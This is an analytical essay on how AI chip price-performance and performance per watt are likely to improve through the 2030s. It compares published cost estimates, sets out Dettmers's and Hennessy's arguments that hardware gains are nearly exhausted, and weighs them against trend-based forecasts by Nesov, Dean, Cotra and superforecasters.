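# How fast AI chips will improve per dollar and per watt through the 2030s

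## How chip price, speed and power set the cost of AI computing

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, processors built to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. To train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, a developer links tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators in a data centre and runs them for months. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run.

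That number has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Most of the growth came from bigger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that the performance a dollar of chips buys has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, though the close match is partly luck because the periods differ. If budgets stopped growing, only the 1.49 times a year from better chips would remain.

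Spending on the largest AI training systems may well stop growing. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, extended the trend in the cost of the largest system and got $140 billion for 2028, which is borderline plausible, and $770 billion for 2030, which probably isn't unless AI becomes much more capable first. The big cloud companies are already close to spending all they can fund from income. A June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But companies can borrow, and an August case study of Anthropic in the same collection judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, so it is unclear when growth would stop. How much computing the hardware could supply after that depends on a few quantities.

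### The hardware

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a factory builds up patterned layers over the whole wafer in hundreds of steps, then a packaging plant cuts it into rectangular dies. The yield is the share of dies without defects. A more expensive wafer or a lower yield raises the cost of each working die. A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology, such as N3 or N2 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Newer nodes generally fit more transistors into each square millimetre.

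The finished die goes into a package, the assembly that protects it and connects it to the rest of the system. In an AI accelerator, the package also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The processor can't do arithmetic until its data arrives, so the memory matters nearly as much as the logic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* names HBM as the most expensive component of an AI chip.

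Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a thousand trillion) on 16-bit numbers. Speed figures need to state the number format, or precision, because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. On 8-bit numbers, the H100 reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Some analysts therefore multiply speed by bit width, which gives the H100 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second in either format.

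No real job reaches a chip's peak speed, and utilisation is the share of that peak that useful work achieves. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) trained a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s and repeated the test through a year of Nvidia software releases. Utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, with no change to the chips. Meta's full-scale training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s reached 41%.

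### From dollars to training compute

These quantities fit together in one identity:

**training compute = spending on the system × peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × training time**

A system of 100,000 H100s costs $4.9 billion at $49,000 per chip, including everything around the chip. Each dollar buys about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so the system peaks at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation for three and a half months, or 9.2 million seconds, it performs about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov puts the frontier models of 2024 at roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

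Because the terms multiply, growth in one multiplies growth in the others, but some can grow only so far. Utilisation cannot pass 100%. IAPS cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about a third of past growth in training compute to longer runs, 40% to more chips and 27% to better ones. But runs cannot keep getting longer, because one that takes years will finish on obsolete hardware. Once spending on the largest system is flat, peak FLOP/s per dollar (price-performance) is the only term that can keep compounding for decades.

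Spending in the identity means the purchase cost of the system. A single run costs much less, because the developer keeps the hardware afterwards. Patel and Nishball assume that an H100 costs its owner $1.42 an hour. At that rate, using 100,000 of them for three and a half months costs about $360 million, compared with $4.9 billion to build the system.

### What one H100 does for its money

Over its life a single H100 performs

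10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

if it runs for four years at 40% utilisation. Divided by $49,000, that is about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

Four years is a fair guess at how long a chip is used to train frontier models. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The example also generously assumes that the chip is busy every hour of those four years. Epoch AI assumes an average load of 71% in its cost model for a one-gigawatt data centre, which would reduce the example's result to about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

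Hourly costs give a rough check. At $1.42 an hour, four years cost $49,800. By July 2026 the hourly cost had dropped to $1.17, or $41,000 over four years, according to *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* from SemiAnalysis, which also published Patel and Nishball's benchmarks. These figures include running costs such as electricity and the $49,000 does not, so they should not agree exactly, but they support 10¹⁸ as a rough estimate.

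### What the $49,000 pays for

The figure comes from a footnote by Nesov in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*. It starts from a reference design for 1,024 H100s, with $33,800 per chip for servers and $8,200 for networking. Nesov added a guess of $2,000 per chip for wiring together 100,000 chips, and another $5,000 per chip for land, construction, power and cooling, assuming a $500 million campus.

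That last item looks too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists xAI's Colossus at 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Facility power is typically 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment, so each chip accounts for about 1.15 kilowatts of equipment power. At $14 a watt, the site costs about $16,000 per chip. The total cost per chip would then be around $60,000, and the yield about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. However, charging the whole building to the first generation of chips overstates the cost, because a building outlasts several generations.

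A newer estimate, made by the research firm Bernstein in June 2026, covers Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) reported it in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. A rack of 72 processors draws 220 kilowatts and costs about $9.1 million. Racks use about 78% of a site's power, so a gigawatt site can power 3,557 of them.

| | H100 campus, per chip | Typical AI data centre, per GW of server power | Vera Rubin site, per GW of total power |
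|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $44,000 | $30 billion | $32.3 billion |
| Buildings, power, cooling, land | $5,000 | $14 billion | $15 billion |
| All-in cost | $49,000 | $44 billion | $47.3 billion |

The gap between the last two columns is larger than it looks, because a gigawatt of site power supports only about 0.78 gigawatts of racks. Per gigawatt of server power, the Vera Rubin site costs about $60 billion. Foxconn's chairman has given the same total, rack count and rack price, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Because even the rack counts match exactly, the figures probably have a common origin and add little confirmation. Bernstein's rack price also includes a forecast that HBM will rise from $16.6 to about $53 per gigabyte by 2027.

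Accelerators account for less than half of the data centre's cost. Bernstein puts the 72 processors in each rack at $3.96 million and their HBM at $1.09 million, which comes to about $18 billion across the site, or 38% of the total. Halving the price of accelerators would make the data centre only about a fifth cheaper.

### Where power comes in

Performance per watt is operations per second for each watt of power, which equals operations per joule because a watt is a joule per second. The H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at its 16-bit peak. Analysts can also include more than the chip's own power. Epoch AI separates the power of the GPUs, the servers, all computing equipment and the whole facility. The Colossus data center uses 1.5 kilowatts of facility power per chip, and counting all of it lowers the H100's figure by more than half.

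Electricity itself is a small part of the cost. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt site spends $1.3 billion a year on it, even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $7.9 billion a year in depreciation. Powering an H100 for four years at 1.5 kilowatts costs about $4,400 at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price in Epoch AI's cost model.

Power matters more as a limit than as an expense. A developer with a one-gigawatt grid connection can run about 670,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, regardless of budget, and getting more computing from that site requires more operations per joule. Efficiency also lowers construction costs, since cooling and electrical equipment scale with the watts they handle. Epoch AI finds that performance per watt and per dollar have improved at roughly the same rate, so a dollar of AI chips has kept drawing about the same power. If that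 continues, spending the same amount on chips each year would add about the same power demand each year.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources state progress as a yearly multiple and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years. At 1.4 times a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.336, or about two years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Gain over ten years |
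|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 3.8 years | 12.6 years | 6× |
| 1.3× | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 14× |
| 1.4× | 2.1 years | 6.8 years | 29× |
| 1.5× | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 58× |
| 5× | 5 months | 1.4 years | 10 million× |

The rows from 1.2 to 1.5 look like minor disagreements and end up almost ten times apart after a decade.

Price-performance, or speed per dollar, improves at the rate speed doubles minus the rate price doubles. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of these GPUs doubled every 1.43 years and their release price every 5.03 years. Subtracting 0.20 price doublings a year from 0.70 speed doublings leaves half a doubling a year, so speed per dollar doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4 times a year.

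### Why published measures disagree

Two analysts can compare the same two chips and report quite different progress. Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation, peaks at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 1,200 watts. Against the H100 it comes out like this:

| Measure | GB200 relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 2.5× |
| Peak speed per dollar of chip price, H100 at its 2023 price | 2.1× |
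| Peak speed per dollar of chip price, H100 at its 2025 price | 1.8× |
| Peak speed per dollar of servers, networking and storage, 2025 prices | 1.4× |
| Peak speed per dollar of hourly ownership cost, July 2026 | 1.6× |
| Peak speed per watt of chip power | 1.5× |
| Tokens per dollar, running DeepSeek R1 at 41 tokens a second per user | 12× |

The chip-price rows use Epoch AI's figures, which cover only the accelerator. The rows differ because the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and a new chip looks better when compared with the old one's launch price than with its current price. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses the price customers pay, but for Google's it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e shows almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100.

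The all-in row uses Patel and Nishball's costs of $250,000 for a server with eight H100s and $3.9 million for a rack with 72 GB200s. Spreading such costs over time requires an assumption about how long the equipment lasts. In Epoch AI's model, a data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Measured gains can be much larger or smaller than peak speeds suggest. SemiAnalysis' twelvefold gain is for generating tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and it rises to 63-fold at 99 tokens a second per user. Fast responses from a large model depend heavily on moving data between chips, and a GB200 rack has fast links among 72 chips, compared with eight in an H100 server. For training, Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that no one had yet completed a large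 run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the copper connections inside the racks kept failing. The GB200 had to train at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to match it per dollar of ownership cost.

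## The view that hardware gains are nearly exhausted

If budgets level off, only price-performance can keep compounding, and some researchers think it has little room left to improve. The fullest case comes from Tim Dettmers, a professor at Carnegie Mellon and researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who is known for methods of running models on low-precision numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argued that the last generation of significant GPU improvements has already arrived. John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford, took a milder position in slides from January 2026.

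### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Dettmers starts from the physical layout of a computer. An arithmetic operation takes about the same time wherever its data is stored, but the time needed to fetch that data depends on distance. A larger memory takes up more room, so its contents are further away on average. His example is the cache, a small memory on the processor chip that holds data the processor will soon need. Chips have two or three levels of cache built from the same kind of memory cell, called SRAM. The larger levels are slower simply because signals have further to travel.

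In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave figures that fit this. Reading one number from a small 8-kilobyte memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes about 50, 45 of them to carry the address out and the data back. Reading it from outside the chip takes roughly ten times more than that. A multiplication and an addition together take about 1.5 picojoules, so a processor that fetched every number from outside would use hundreds of times more energy on fetching than on arithmetic. Chips avoid this by reusing each number many times after fetching it.

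Dettmers says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is too strong as a general rule, though the argument also works if they grow in proportion to distance. The delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length, but designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow roughly in proportion to length.

### Smaller transistors help arithmetic more than memory

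Shrinking transistors makes arithmetic much cheaper but data movement only a little cheaper, so memory becomes relatively more expensive and takes up more of the chip. Dettmers writes that almost all of the area now goes to memory, and that a chip with 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 times an H100) would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough. "Almost all" is an exaggeration for at least one AI chip. Memory took up 44% of the area of Google's TPU v2, from 2017, and arithmetic took up 39%, according to Hennessy's slides.

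The trend itself has good support. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can flow between memory and processor, rose only 17-fold. The price of HBM per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth also rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, the standard type of computer memory, and DRAM is improving more slowly than it used to. A fourfold increase in the capacity of a DRAM die once took three to six years, and the latest one will take more than ten.

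Perhaps the best figure supporting this view comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by just 5.6% a year, before adjusting for inflation, among the fastest Nvidia GPUs of each year from 2007 to 2025. At that rate, it takes nearly 13 years to double.

The first two steps of the argument are stronger for running models than for training them. When a model runs, it writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Ma and Patterson say memory limits this work. Training processes many tokens together and reuses each weight, so arithmetic is more often the limit. The H100s in the training runs described earlier reached 41% to 54% of their peak speed, so memory was not leaving most of their arithmetic capacity idle.

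### Gains that come only once

From here Dettmers concludes that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and have since relied on one-off features. He lists six, in this order:

| Feature | What it does | First Nvidia data-centre GPUs to have it |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | Halve the data per number compared with 32 bits and make multiplication cheaper | 2016 |
| Tensor Cores | Multiply small matrices with a single instruction | 2017 |
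| HBM | Puts stacked memory beside the processor | 2016 |
| Tensor memory accelerator | Copies data between slow and fast memory and works out the addresses | 2022 |
| 8-bit numbers | Halve the bits again | 2022 (8-bit integers came earlier) |
| 4-bit numbers | Halve the bits again | 2024 (4-bit integers came earlier) |

Taken literally, the 2018 peak is wrong. Epoch AI's measured trend shows price-performance still rising, and the GB200 offers about twice the peak speed per dollar of chip price that the H100 did in 2023. A better reading is that price-performance would have stopped rising without these features. The date still fits poorly, because the first three features on the list appeared in 2016 and 2017, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The argument doesn't depend on an exact year, but it does require that designers can't repeat the gains.

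Tensor Cores are the clearest case of a gain that can't be repeated on anything like the same scale. Dally explains that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction, 20 times the energy of one multiplication and addition. The first Tensor Cores did 128 operations per instruction, which cut this overhead to 22% of the energy spent on arithmetic. It is now about 11%, so removing the rest would save only about a tenth of the energy used for instructions and arithmetic together.

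Gains from shorter number formats may also be nearly exhausted. Halving the bits in each number cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, because the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Nvidia has halved the bits three times, from 32 to 4, and only two more halvings would reach a single bit. Dettmers doubts that even those are worth much. He says that his own research identified the best low-bit formats, that chip makers have adopted them, and that any further change will trade memory use against speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues also find it implausible that the cuts could continue. Dally, however, thinks formats can go "quite a bit less than four bits".

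HBM fits the list least well because the stacks keep improving, even though a designer can switch to stacked memory only once. Ma and Patterson list a bandwidth per stack of 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 and 2,048 in 2026. HBM's rising price is a better objection to relying on it.

Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's progress suggests how much is at stake. He counts a 5,000-fold rise in performance per GPU over 12 years:

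- 32-fold from number formats
- threefold from manufacturing technology
- twofold from skipping zeros in the data
- twofold from putting two dies in one package
- the remainder, about 13-fold, from more complex instructions such as those of the Tensor Cores

Only the threefold gain came from better transistors and wiring. It averages a factor of 1.1 a year, compared with about 2 for the whole 5,000-fold rise. These figures measure peak speed per GPU, and the second die adds cost, so they don't translate directly into price-performance. Still, most of the past gain came from the kind of change that Dettmers thinks is used up. Dally, who is more optimistic, grants that "some of the easy things have been mined" but sees room for several more doublings.

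### Whether the list is complete

Even if none of the six gains can recur, a seventh could still appear. To argue that none will, Dettmers makes the general claim that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Ideas about the same problem overlap, so later ones mostly refine earlier ones. Moving to an independent problem brings new gains for a while, as each of the GPU features did, but those gains run out too.

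This is the weakest step in the argument because it generalises from fields such as particle physics and doesn't identify a physical limit on what GPU designers could add next. If designers found a new one-off feature every few years, hardware would still improve steadily. The disagreement is about how often such features will appear.

Dettmers has also changed his mind about the timing. In *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (2023), he already argued that shrinking SRAM no longer made it faster, that power could not keep rising for much longer, and that specialised circuits and low precision were supplying most of the gains. Yet he expected improvements in hardware and algorithms together to last until about 2032. He also guessed that some other advance would appear within two or three years and reach GPUs soon after. Less than three years later, after Nvidia's Blackwell chips had added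 hardware for 4-bit floating-point numbers, he thought the end had come. He doesn't mention the 2032 date in the later essay, and such a large shift suggests that his argument is of little use for predicting timing.

### The gains that remain

Dettmers thinks companies can still improve whole racks of chips, particularly how they move the key-value cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a text without processing it all again. But he believes there is essentially one best way to design such a system, and that the gains will run out "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". After that he expects better HBM, plus chiplets and advanced packaging. Chiplets are small dies joined to act as one large chip, which lowers costs because small dies have higher yields.

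He defended the same position in a podcast debate, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dan Fu of Together AI replied that developers could get much more out of existing chips by raising utilisation. That would give them more computing per dollar, but utilisation can't exceed 100%, so his reply doesn't refute the long-run claim about hardware.

Dettmers uses the hardware claim to support the much wider claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will never happen. The AGI claim also depends on his views on robotics, research and economics, and the hardware claim can be right even if the AGI claim is wrong. The hardware claim bears more directly on costs. Dettmers says that each further step in AI performance requires exponentially more computation, which better GPUs used to offset, and that without them costs must grow exponentially. To a large extent they already do, since training budgets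 are growing much faster than price-performance, according to Epoch AI's figures.

### Hennessy's milder version

Hennessy judges that the first decade of domain-specific chips, each designed for one kind of work, is nearly over and that the easy gains are "largely harvested". General-purpose processors had improved for decades because the number of transistors on a chip doubled regularly (Moore's law) and the power each transistor used fell to match (Dennard scaling). His slides date the end of both trends to about 2012. Progress then moved to domain-specific chips, which do more arithmetic for each memory access and devote less to control circuits.

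His figures for Google's TPUs also show memory bandwidth growing more slowly than computing speed. From TPU v2 to TPU v7, peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, from 46 to 2,300 trillion FLOP/s, while memory bandwidth rose 12-fold.

He also notes that FLOP/s is the easiest feature to keep scaling, and that FLOP/s per watt grows more slowly because part of each chip's extra speed comes from drawing more power. The gap has been modest over the long run. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that for the top Nvidia GPUs from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed grew by 69% a year and speed per watt by 55%. The gap was larger from the H100 to the GB200, with speed rising 2.5-fold but speed per watt only 1.5-fold.

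Hennessy doesn't conclude that improvement is over. He calls for designing new algorithms, models and architectures together with better manufacturing. One possibility he raises is denser three-dimensional stacking of chips, which still has problems with cooling, reliability and connection density.

### Predictions for the 2030s

Neither of them gives a growth rate for the 2030s. On Dettmers's view, price-performance should rise slowly as memory and packaging improve. Two of the rates above suggest roughly how much. At 5.6% a year, the trend in memory bandwidth per dollar, price-performance would grow 1.7-fold in a decade. At the pace of Dally's threefold gain from manufacturing, it would grow 2.5-fold. If it instead grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, the gain would be 29-fold.

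Dettmers would be wrong if useful computing per dollar of all-in cost kept rising substantially in systems released after 2027. The comparison should use the same number format and exclude savings from lower supplier margins, which are a different kind of one-time gain. One good generation would not be enough to show this, because it could be another isolated gain. But growth of 1.3 times a year from 2027 to 2033 would make systems almost five times as cost-effective, which would be very hard to reconcile with his view. A format well below 4 bits that trained frontier models without losing quality would refute his claim about number formats.

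If Hennessy is right, progress will be slower and will depend on redesigning chips and models together, and performance per watt will grow more slowly than performance per chip. His view would look wrong if performance per watt kept its past pace through routine revisions of existing designs, or if thorough redesigns brought almost no improvement. Many outcomes lie between those two, so his view is easier to accept than Dettmers's but doesn't narrow a forecast very much.

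## The view that improvement continues near its past rate

Vladimir Nesov projects that performance per dollar will grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year through the 2030s and 2040s. Dettmers sees a run of one-off gains as a sign that progress is ending, but Nesov thinks past progress probably consisted largely of such gains.

*Slowdown After 2028* takes its rate from Epoch AI, which at the time estimated that speed per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.39 times a year. Nesov checked that rate by comparing two complete systems in 16-bit arithmetic. A 2024 system of H100s cost about $45,000 per chip, and each chip runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A GB200 system for 2026 costs about $55,000 per chip, and each chip runs at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Speed per dollar therefore roughly doubled in two years, or grew 1.42 times a year.

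That is a single comparison, and it depends heavily on the price of an H100. At Patel and Nishball's 2025 prices, the gain was only 1.4-fold over two years, or 1.2-fold a year, partly because the H100 had become cheaper by then.

### Why Nesov trusts the trend

Nesov says that Moore's law in its original form, growth in transistors per die, has mostly stopped, but computing per dollar has kept improving. Computing per dollar also improved through several changes of technology in the past. AI Impacts describes data from Rieber and Muehlhauser in which it grew about tenfold every five years from 1940 to 2014, a period that began before the transistor was invented.

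In the discussion under the post, Nesov adds that it was always hard to predict what would keep Moore's law going, even while it continued. Advanced packaging might keep it going now, since it could make the parts of a data centre outside the chips cheaper per transistor. Those parts could also keep improving even if the chips stalled.

Nesov is wary of adjusting the forecast for "one-time" factors because the trend is probably made of them, and different people notice different ones at different times. This is a good reply to Dettmers, whose list shows that six known gains are largely used up, because a similar list might have looked just as final in earlier decades.

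But the reply doesn't show that new gains will arrive at the old pace. Nesov calls the trend an anchor, something to adjust predictions around. It is also unclear which past rate to use. Rieber and Muehlhauser's data show growth of 1.77 times a year from 2000 to 2014. Grace (2017) tentatively found that progress had become slower than usual, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, put the doubling time from 2008 to 2018 at three to four years, which means growth of about 1.2 times a year. These series cover different processors and prices, so they don't form a single curve. Still, growth of 1.2 times a year gives a sixfold gain in a decade, while 1.77 times a year gives a 300-fold gain. The record is much better evidence that improvement will continue than that it will continue at 1.4 times a year.

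### A forecast built from separate factors

A LessWrong user called romeo reached almost the same rate in the comments by a different method. His growth rates for chip efficiency, chip production and the leading company's share of chips match those in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. He also writes about *AI 2027* as one of its authors, so he is almost certainly Romeo Dean.

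His method splits price-performance in two:

**FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per unit of chip area × chip area per dollar**

| Factor | Past growth per year | Forecast per year to 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.25× | 1.1–1.2× |
| FLOP/s per transistor (chip design) | 1.1× | no separate figure |
| FLOP/s per unit of area | 1.35× | 1.25× |
| Chip area per dollar | no figure | 1.1× |
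| FLOP/s per dollar | no figure | about 1.4× |

Dean expects density to grow more slowly as manufacturers move to nodes branded 2 and 1.4 nanometres, using new lithography machines from ASML. If design improvements keep contributing a factor of 1.1 a year, speed per area would grow by a factor of 1.21 to 1.32 a year. His figure of 1.25 is near the middle of that range, and he also allows for occasional jumps from new kinds of computing or manufacturing.

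Two predictions cited in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* show how uncertain the density figure is. The semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the shrinking of chip features would level off around 2028. Veedrac argued in 2021 that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well manufacturers can stack circuits in 3D. At 1.15 times a year, a 20-fold rise takes 21 years, so Dean's forecast would fit within Veedrac's limits but not the roadmap's.

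The figure for area per dollar combines a 5% yearly fall in manufacturing costs with a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's profit margin shrinks. Spread over 20 years, the fourfold gain averages 1.07 times a year. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.05 and 1.07 gives 1.41, which matches his total. Without the margin gain, the total is 1.31 times a year.

Nesov disputes both parts. Wafers are becoming more complicated to make, so their cost per area probably won't fall, and Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. Removing that margin would raise computing per dollar by a third, far short of fourfold. If area per dollar didn't improve, Dean's forecast would drop to 1.25 times a year, or about ninefold in a decade.

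Dean attributes most past growth to density and little to design, while Nvidia's Bill Dally credits more complex instructions with far more of the gain than manufacturing. Part of the difference is in how they assign credit, since designers need denser transistors to fit the circuits for those instructions. But if Dally's split is more accurate, future growth depends more on new design ideas, which are harder to forecast than density.

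One clear advantage of Dean's forecast is that its past rates hold the number format constant, so it doesn't depend on formats continuing to shrink below 4 bits. Mixing formats can greatly exaggerate progress. "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's progress, mixes them, and Del Sozzo and colleagues say it gives a growth estimate nearly double their own.

### Extrapolating a trend or defending each factor

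Nesov doesn't think anyone can reconstruct the trend from specific causes this far ahead. Extrapolating the trend leaves room for improvements that nobody has thought of yet. But because extrapolation leaves out the causes, it can't predict when the trend will end, for instance if flat spending also slows chip research, as another commenter suggested.

Dean's forecast is easier to check because he has to defend every factor in it. If wafer prices rose as fast as density, for example, that would count against the forecast long before the 2040s. But small errors in the factors compound over time. Lowering both of his main factors by 0.05 gives an improvement of 1.26 times a year, or 10-fold over ten years, while raising both by 0.05 gives about 1.5 times a year, or 56-fold.

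Both methods give about 1.4, but this is weak confirmation because both start from Epoch AI's data and Dean knew Nesov's figure when he made his estimate. Earlier in the discussion, Dean had guessed that hardware would improve by a factor of 1.2 a year per unit of area. He combined this with growth of 1.3 a year in the area of chips produced to get about 1.55 for total compute. Nesov reached the same total from growth of 1.1 a year in spending and 1.4 in price-performance, so they disagreed about how much of the growth in compute would come from better hardware.

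Both forecasts also assume that AI does not transform the economy or chip design first. Nesov doesn't particularly expect that to hold, and Dean's figures apply only if there is no AGI by 2045. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean expected AI companies to automate some chip design in 2027, but expected this to raise the average chip's efficiency only slightly, to 2.4 times that of an H100 instead of 2.2 times on the existing trend.

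### Other forecasts for the 2030s

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate when companies could afford to train transformative AI. Her price forecast covered most of the century. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, so that computing per dollar would grow by a factor of 1.32 a year, and that it would level off after a millionfold improvement. Like Nesov, she gave weight to the older and faster trend because it had lasted longer and continued through changes in hardware. She considered these price forecasts the least robust numbers in her report, especially after 2040.

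The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about the lowest retail price of computing. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their median answers imply this price will halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. They gave less weight to new technologies such as optical computing, and their question didn't cover improvements specific to machine learning.

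*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also forecasts slow progress, with a halving every three to four years or longer. It gives an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic, on the grounds that it is hard to imagine engineers suddenly making much faster progress after a slow decade.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu at Epoch AI forecast that GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all of the progress. To forecast the limit, they assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors.

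| Forecast | Period | Growth in price-performance per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, *Slowdown After 2028* | 2028–2050 | 1.4× | 29× |
| Dean, commenting as romeo | to 2045 | about 1.4× | 29× |
| Cotra's 2020 report | 2025–2100, with a ceiling | 1.32× | 16× |
| *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* | coming decades | 1.19–1.26× or less | 6–10× or less |
| Superforecasters, reported by Hadshar | 2024–2050 | 1.18× | 5× |
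| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, Epoch AI | to the mid-2030s | no price forecast; speed per GPU stops rising | – |

Forecasts of slow improvement have been the least accurate so far. Epoch AI estimates that chips improved 1.49 times a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Cotra's rate is just below that interval, and the superforecasters' rate is far below it. However, three years is a short test for forecasts that run for decades, and most of the growth came from the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

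Cotra also forecast the level of prices fairly well, after a large revision. In 2022 she raised her estimate for 2025 about tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, because Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip she had based her earlier estimate on, big companies paid a half to a third of the rental prices she had assumed, and utilisation had improved from a third to about half. A GB200 running for four years at 40% utilisation provides about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of chip price, or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ at Nesov's all-in cost. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was only 7 × 10¹⁷. Some of them had used outdated data and predicted future prices higher than those already available.

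In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also judged Cotra "pretty close" on operations per dollar. Her date for AGI now looks too late mainly because she underestimated progress in algorithms.

It is too early to tell whether Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's ceiling is right, and reaching it might matter little for AI. Their figure excludes three-dimensional chip designs and Tensor Cores, which already gave the H100 about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers in 2022.

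Dean's *Compute Forecast* ends in 2027, but its figures can be used to check the rate behind his longer forecast. He projected that the all-in cost of computing equal to one H100 would fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025 and $15,000 in 2027, so computing per dollar would improve 1.35-fold a year. The 2025 figure was about right, since Nesov's GB200 cost works out at $22,000 per H100 equivalent. The 2027 figure looks too low. Even if Nvidia's Rubin processors reach the 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic that Dean expected, Bernstein's estimate for a Vera Rubin site implies about $21,000 per H100 equivalent for servers and networking, or $31,000 with the building. Google's cheaper chips would bring the average down, but probably not by the half needed to reach $15,000.

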